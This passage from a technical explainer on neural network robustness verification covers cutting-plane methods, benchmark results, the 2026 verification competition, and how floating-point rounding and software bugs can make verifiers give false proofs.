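A cut like this is useless in the search tree that produced it. The verifier split on unit 1 first, so the inequality already holds in the half of the tree where z1 = 1. In the half where z1 = 0, the only remaining case has z3 = 1, so it holds there too. Zhou and colleagues deal with this in two ways.

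The verifier first tries to shorten the cut, because often only some of the decisions in a finished case were needed for the proof. On the two-input network at ε = 0.4, for example, the case with h1 on and h2 off has a lower bound of 0.2, which gives the cut z1 − z2 ≤ 0. But fixing h2 off alone gives the same bound, so the verifier can drop the decision about h1 and conclude that z2 = 1, which is new information in the rest of the tree.

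To find such decisions, BICCOS keeps the decisions with a positive multiplier, since these contribute to the bound. It ranks the others by how much they raised the bound when the verifier made them, tentatively drops the low-scoring ones, and recomputes the bound. If the bound is still positive, the shorter cut is valid. Planet shortens its recorded constraints for the same reason, but with linear programs.

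The other remedy is to grow several small trees before the main search, each with different splits. A cut that is redundant in its own tree may be useful in another. After a few rounds, the verifier keeps all the cuts but only one of the trees.

On a small PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the verifier explored an average of 63,810 cases per hard image without cuts, 28,559 with the MILP solver's cuts, and 9,903 with BICCOS, which can use the solver's cuts as well as its own. Each average covers only the images that version verified, so the three averages are not over exactly the same images. On some other networks the average rose with the stronger versions, possibly because they verified harder images.

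### Results on the PGD-trained benchmark networks

The usual test for these methods is a set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020), whose verifier used a semidefinite relaxation that also tracks products of pairs of variables. The networks are "verification-agnostic" because they were not trained to be easy to verify, and most were adversarially trained. They are therefore a better test of PGD training than the specially regularized networks that earlier solvers handled well.

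The table shows the verified accuracy that Zhou and colleagues reported at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. It leaves out two networks with mixed training. The last column shows the share of images on which attacks failed.

| Network | ERAN | β-CROWN, no cuts | GCP-CROWN, solver's cuts | BICCOS | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 44.5% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
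| CIFAR-10, small | 41.5% | 45.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, small, variant | 45.0% | 46.5% | 48.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 38.0% | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger, variant | 53.5% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

ERAN is an older verifier, but the version in the table dates from 2021 and relaxes several ReLUs together, so it can get past the barrier that Salman and colleagues described. It still proved far fewer images robust than β-CROWN on the MNIST network. Its time limit is unknown, but it averaged 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for β-CROWN.

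The other three methods had 200 seconds per image. The percentages are multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with a sample of 200 images, the number Davis and colleagues used on these benchmarks. BICCOS therefore left about two images undecided on the MNIST network and on each of the small CIFAR-10 networks. A simpler version, without the solver's cuts or the additional trees, verified 76.5 percent of the MNIST images. These were all the images that the attacks failed to break, so this is the exact robust accuracy on the sample. With only 200 images, the figure for the full test set could differ by several points.

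This is a large improvement on the 19 percent that a MILP solver proved in 2018 on a small MNIST network trained with PGD alone, at a radius of only 0.1. The comparison is rough because the networks and their training differ. MILP solvers have remained competitive on some networks. Venus2, which splits on ReLUs and gives the resulting cases to a MILP solver, proved only 35.5 percent on the MNIST network. But on the small CIFAR-10 network it proved 47.5 percent, two points more than β-CROWN, though it took five times as long. It produced no results on the two larger networks.

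The larger CIFAR-10 network remains the hardest to verify in the table. About 21 images are undecided, so its exact robust accuracy on the sample could be from 54.5 to 65 percent. The range for its variant is 62 to 63.5 percent. The first network looks slightly more robust based on attacks alone, but the proofs don't establish which of the two is more robust.

More recent work has not clearly narrowed that range. *Clip-and-Verify* reports 51.5 percent on the larger network and 60.5 percent on its variant when it adds clipping to BICCOS. Both figures are below those in the table. But BICCOS alone reached only 51.0 and 59.5 percent in the same runs, so clipping helped slightly, and a difference in hardware or settings must have lowered the results by more than clipping raised them. These differences in percentages amount to one or two images each. Clipping also cut the average time on the larger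 network from 10.8 to 7.7 seconds.

### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN combines nearly all of these methods, including BICCOS, and placed first in the 2026 competition. For smaller networks it still uses a mixed-integer formulation, with l and u from α-CROWN in place of bounds from linear programs. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems in total. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The table shows the top four of the 13 tools, along with SuperSimple, which the organizers included as a baseline.

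| Tool | Place | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without an answer if neither the attack nor the bounds decide the problem. It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 percent as many proofs. Part of the difference comes from benchmarks on which it produced no results. Still, on these problems a simple attack finds most of the counterexamples that any tool finds, whereas most of the proofs need more than a single round of bounds.

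Vibecheck came within 3 percent of the winning score. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, MILP solving and GPU-based branch and bound.

### What became of the SMT solvers

NeuralSAT, which placed fourth, continues the SMT approach. Like Planet, it uses a SAT-style search that learns a new constraint from every contradiction. It uses fast approximate bounds to check whether the decisions so far could still lead to a counterexample, whereas Reluplex used the simplex method. Unlike many other teams, its developers do not tune it for individual benchmarks. The organizers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample.

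The constraints that a SAT-style solver learns contain the same information as BICCOS's cuts, but the solver stores them as logical statements rather than inequalities. For example, the solver can use "units 1 and 3 are not both off" only after it has fixed one of the units to off, which forces the other on. Zhou and colleagues point out that the equivalent inequality can improve the bounds before then, and they suggest turning the solver's learned constraints into cuts as future work.

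Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, did not enter the 2026 competition, but its developers are still improving it. Davis and colleagues added their lookahead to it, where simulated splits can also show that a unit is permanently on. If another unit's input is at least 0.1 in one half of a split and at least 0.3 in the other, that unit is on in both halves, so the solver can fix it for good, even if its lower bound was negative before the split. On one benchmark, lookahead raised the number of problems solved from 30 to 47 out of 235. Marabou runs on ordinary processors and still has difficulty with larger networks. On an MNIST network with six layers of 256 units, it settled about half of 500 problems with a limit of 30 minutes each.

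### How large the networks are

The competition includes some networks of realistic size, but most of them were not trained with PGD. Its largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, and in many of its problems the attacker can change only a few pixels. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks have about 20 layers each, and one is almost identical to ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Their size is uncertain, since Ladner and colleagues list 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, while Zhou and colleagues give 14.4 to 31.6 million for the versions they tested. These networks were trained with CROWN bounds to make them verifiable.

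That training makes a great difference to how many problems can be verified. With clipping and BICCOS, α,β-CROWN proved 131 of 200 problems on the CIFAR-100 networks and 144 of 200 on the TinyImageNet network, where attacks had shown that at most 168 and 157 could be proved. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these benchmarks, had removed the problems that CROWN could solve alone. *Clip-and-Verify* describes these networks as substantially larger than the larger PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, yet the same method left a wider gap between the number proved and the upper bound on that network than on the TinyImageNet one.

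Size remains a problem even with certified training. Another 2026 benchmark draws on six certified networks, each of which its author tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, widening the network raised ordinary accuracy from 83.5 to 85.4 percent but lowered verified accuracy from 66.0 to 60.3 percent. The share of images on which the verifier ran out of time rose from 6.6 to 14.3 percent. The wider network may be at least as robust as the narrower one, but the verifier timed out on too many images to determine this.

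Three of the competition's benchmarks involve PGD or a similar form of adversarial training:

- One contains two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The first had only PGD training, and the second also had a small interval-bound loss. They have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.
- Another contains two sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,000 parameters. A large language model converts each sentence to a list of numbers first, but the proof covers only the small classifier.
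- The third is an object detector based on YOLOv2, with a much smaller network in place of the original one. Its training included an L1 penalty. Ladner and colleagues list up to 37 million parameters for it, but that entry also gives the wrong input size and seems to belong to a different benchmark.

The vision transformers are a demanding test because they contain products and exponentials as well as ReLUs. The α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed this benchmark, chose images for which PGD found no adversarial example in 1,000 restarts and which simple bounds could not verify. At a radius of 1/255, β-CROWN proved 59 percent of these images robust, and clipping raised the figure to 61 percent, leaving 39 percent undecided. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger of these two transformers.

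There is little evidence for networks of intermediate size, and it is discouraging. Mao and colleagues could not prove a single image robust on PGD-trained networks with over 10 million weights, less than a tenth as many as VGG-16 has.

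## How rounding errors limit an exact answer

An exact verifier's proof applies to a network computed in real arithmetic, without rounding. Computers usually store numbers to only about 7 significant digits (single precision) or about 16 (double precision), so small errors arise both in the solver and in the network when it runs. These errors make no difference on an image whose smallest margin is well above or below zero. But if the smallest margin is almost zero, the solver may give a wrong answer, or an answer that is right for the network in real arithmetic but wrong for the program that classifies images.

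### Where the errors enter

MILP solvers allow for rounding errors by using tolerances. A solver treats a constraint as satisfied if the violation is tiny, perhaps a millionth, and treats a binary variable as 0 or 1 if its value is close enough.

Solvers accept binary variables that are slightly off from 0 or 1, and large coefficients magnify this error. In the MILP encoding, the output y of an unstable ReLU must satisfy y ≤ u·a, where u is the upper bound on the unit's input and a is its binary variable. Suppose the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as 0. A unit that should be off can then output up to 0.00002 if u is 2, or up to 0.01 if loose bounds put u at 1,000. Tight bounds therefore make the answer more reliable as well as faster to find. Tjeng and colleagues also suggest that setting tiny weights to zero could reduce the numerical problems that a wide range of coefficients causes for the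 solver.

The deployed network's rounding errors depend partly on the order in which it adds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision. Working from left to right, a computer can get 0, because the format has no room for the final digit of 2⁵³ + 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Image classifiers don't normally contain numbers this large, but the same effect changes the last digits of ordinary sums. Different hardware may add the terms in different orders, and with parallel processing the order can vary from run to run.

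More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this problem, because the proof would still be about the ideal network. Szász and colleagues found that the guarantees of all the verifiers they tested could fail for deployed networks. Jia and Rinard (2020) had earlier shown in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point error made some of a complete verifier's robustness claims wrong on a pretrained network.

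### A margin smaller than the tolerance

The two-input network from the earlier sections has a smallest margin of 1 − 2ε, so it is robust at every radius below 0.5. Suppose a solver has a tolerance of 0.000001.

At ε = 0.4999999, the network is robust, because a counterexample needs h1 + h2 to be at least 1 and the sum can reach only 0.9999998. The smallest margin, 0.0000002, is within the solver's tolerance, so the solver may report a counterexample that does not exist.

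At ε = 0.5000001, the smallest margin is −0.0000002, so a counterexample exists. But if rounding raises the solver's lower bound on the margin by 0.0000005, the bound becomes positive and the solver wrongly reports a proof that none exists.

Anyone can catch the false counterexample by running the network on it, provided that the run is accurate enough. The false proof is much harder to catch because it comes with no specific input to test. On this network, though, an error of up to 0.000001 in the margin can change the answer only at radii within 0.0000005 of 0.5.

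A verifier can keep its own rounding errors from invalidating its proofs by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This makes the bounds very slightly looser, but they remain valid for the ideal network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier PyRAT keeps its bounds valid under floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Proving a property of the deployed network is harder, because the proof has to cover every order of operations the hardware might use. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certification for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. Developers can also deploy the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where they can put a firm limit on the rounding error.

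### Time limits are a separate problem

A solver can also leave the error rate uncertain without making any mistakes. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on the small certified ConvNet at ε = 0.1 with the MILP solver Gurobi and two open-source alternatives, Cbc and GLPK.

| Solver | Adversarial error | Unresolved images out of 10,000 | Mean time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 0 | 3.5 |
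| Cbc | 4.30–4.82% | 52 | 18.9 |
| GLPK | 3.50–7.30% | 380 | 35.8 |

The ranges for Cbc and GLPK are wide because those solvers ran out of time on some images. GLPK found even fewer counterexamples than PGD, which gave an error of 4.11 percent. Both ranges contain Gurobi's figure, so the totals show no contradiction between the solvers, which could still have disagreed about individual images.

### Rerunning the counterexamples

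The organizers of the solver competition have to decide how accurate a counterexample must be. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples whose inputs and outputs violated the constraints by a small amount. A network can be robust in the exact input box but fail in a slightly larger one, so under this rule one tool could prove robustness, another could return a counterexample, and both could count as correct.

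For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy the specification with no tolerance. They ran the network on each submitted input in a fixed software environment and ignored the output the tool had reported. If the new output also met the conditions exactly, the counterexample was correct. If the output missed by at most 0.0001, they classed the counterexample as "correct with tolerance". Such an answer earned full points but could not count as evidence against a tool that had reported a proof.

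The two-input network at ε = 0.49998, for example, comes closest to a mistake at the point (0.49998, 0), where the margin is 0.00004. One tool could correctly prove robustness while another returned that point, and both would earn full points. If the second tool returned (0.5, 0) instead, the organizers would reject that point because it lies just outside the box.

The reference run also uses rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a counterexample extremely close to the boundary could still be classified differently in another environment. Fixing the environment makes the decision repeatable, but the decision still depends on the hardware and software.

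### Benchmarks with known answers

If one tool reports a proof and another finds a valid counterexample, the proof is wrong. But a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample. The organizers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

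*SoundnessBench* can expose such false proofs because its networks have hidden counterexamples. To create them, the researchers chose random points near the edge of each box and trained the network to mislabel these points by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make it classify the rest of the box correctly. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, including PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 counterexamples across the 26 networks.

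They then ran four verifiers, and three produced false proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. The first two shared a software library that mishandled certain average-pooling layers, an error the library's developers have since fixed. Marabou's false proofs involved vision transformers and a network with tanh units. Its developers suspected a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

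None of the four verifiers gave a false proof on the plain convolutional and fully connected ReLU networks, which contained 137 of the hidden counterexamples. This is good evidence that the verifiers are reliable on the kind of network that most of the exact percentages come from. It is weaker evidence about rounding errors, because the hidden counterexamples were not extremely close to the decision boundary. On the two networks where the researchers measured this distance, it averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073, thousands of times the rounding step for single-precision numbers near 1.

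SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the 2026 competition, starts from 100 random logic formulas. Half have a solution, and the benchmark's author knows which. Each true-or-false variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and another becomes positive if any input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample therefore exists only if the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 problems correctly.

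Every problem in the 2025 version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool could therefore have scored well without attempting any proofs. On the benchmark's 60 problems in 2026, five tools each earned credit for 14 proofs. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, its only one in the main track. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

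The penalties also cover missing and invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure how many proofs were false. Agate received 955 penalties in the main track, and its developer reported a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. SobolBox received only two, although it estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and can therefore report robustness without a proof. These results are unsound, according to its own description.

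### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write out its proof so that a simpler, much smaller program can check it. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls direct verification of a mature verifier close to infeasible because the software is so complex.

The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's search, with a leaf for each finished case. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how a list of multipliers can prove that a leaf's linear constraints have no solution. The checker multiplies each constraint by its multiplier, adds the results, and confirms that the total is a contradiction.

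Take the two-input network at ε = 0.4, in the case where both units are on. The constraints are

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = x1 − x2

h1 + h2 ≥ 1

x1 ≤ 0.4

Adding the two equations gives h1 + h2 = 2·x1. Doubling the last inequality gives 2·x1 ≤ 0.8. Together with the third constraint, this gives 1 ≤ 0.8, which is impossible. The proof for this leaf is just the multipliers 1, 1, 1 and 2. The checker can use them regardless of how the verifier found them.

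The other leaves need bounds that come from the ReLUs. For example, if a unit's input is at most 0.8, its output is at most 0.8. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how the proof includes these steps as lemmas. The checker confirms that the problem at the top of the tree is the original one, then works through the tree and checks that each lemma follows a permitted rule.

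If a rounding error has caused a false proof, the check fails at one of the leaves and the user receives a warning. The check can also fail when the network is robust but the written proof contains an error. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) suggests giving a leaf where the check fails to an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, whose proof can replace the faulty part.

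Writing proofs takes extra memory and computation. The verifier keeps two lists of numbers for every variable, recording how it derived the lower and upper bounds, and updates them as it tightens the bounds. The finished proof can also be large, because each leaf needs up to one multiplier per equation. For the small ConvNet, with about 4,800 equations, a proof with 10,000 leaves could contain 48 million multipliers, which would take up nearly 400 megabytes in double precision, or less if many are zero.

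The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou can produce proofs for ReLUs and several other piecewise-linear functions, but its built-in checker also uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have since built a checker in a language that lets them both run the program and prove it correct. Even a perfect checker would confirm only that the network is robust when computed in exact arithmetic, and the deployed network rounds its calculations.

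The 2026 competition did not require proofs of robustness, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

### Which images rounding could affect

Rounding errors could change the answer only for images whose nearest counterexample lies almost exactly at the edge of the box. On the PGD-trained network with two layers of 200 ReLUs, the 572 breakable images had minimum distortions between 0 and 0.1, an average of about 6 images per 0.001 of distance.

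Suppose the images were ten times as dense near 0.1 and the smallest margin fell by 1 for every 0.1 increase in the radius. An error of 0.0001 in the margin would then shift the apparent minimum distortion by 0.00001. A range that small would contain less than one image on average, and one image changes the error rate by 0.01 percentage points. This estimate is rough, but rounding would have to be far worse, or the images far more concentrated, to change the result noticeably.

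Training does little to push counterexamples much farther out than the training radius, so it could leave many images with their nearest counterexample close to the edge of the box. The network in this example was trained with a larger radius than it was tested with, so it should be less exposed to this problem than the ConvNets of Xiao and colleagues, which used the same radius for both. Even for those ConvNets, 100 wrong answers out of 10,000 would change the error rate by only one percentage point.

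The distances from the 2017 experiment are even less sensitive to rounding. Rounding could affect the binary search only when the search tested a radius almost equal to the true distance, and it stopped at a precision of 0.001 anyway.

Software bugs are a greater concern because they can produce false proofs on images far from the boundary. But a false proof can only make a network look more robust than it is. It would not undermine the finding that PGD missed many adversarial examples, which is based on the solver's counterexamples.
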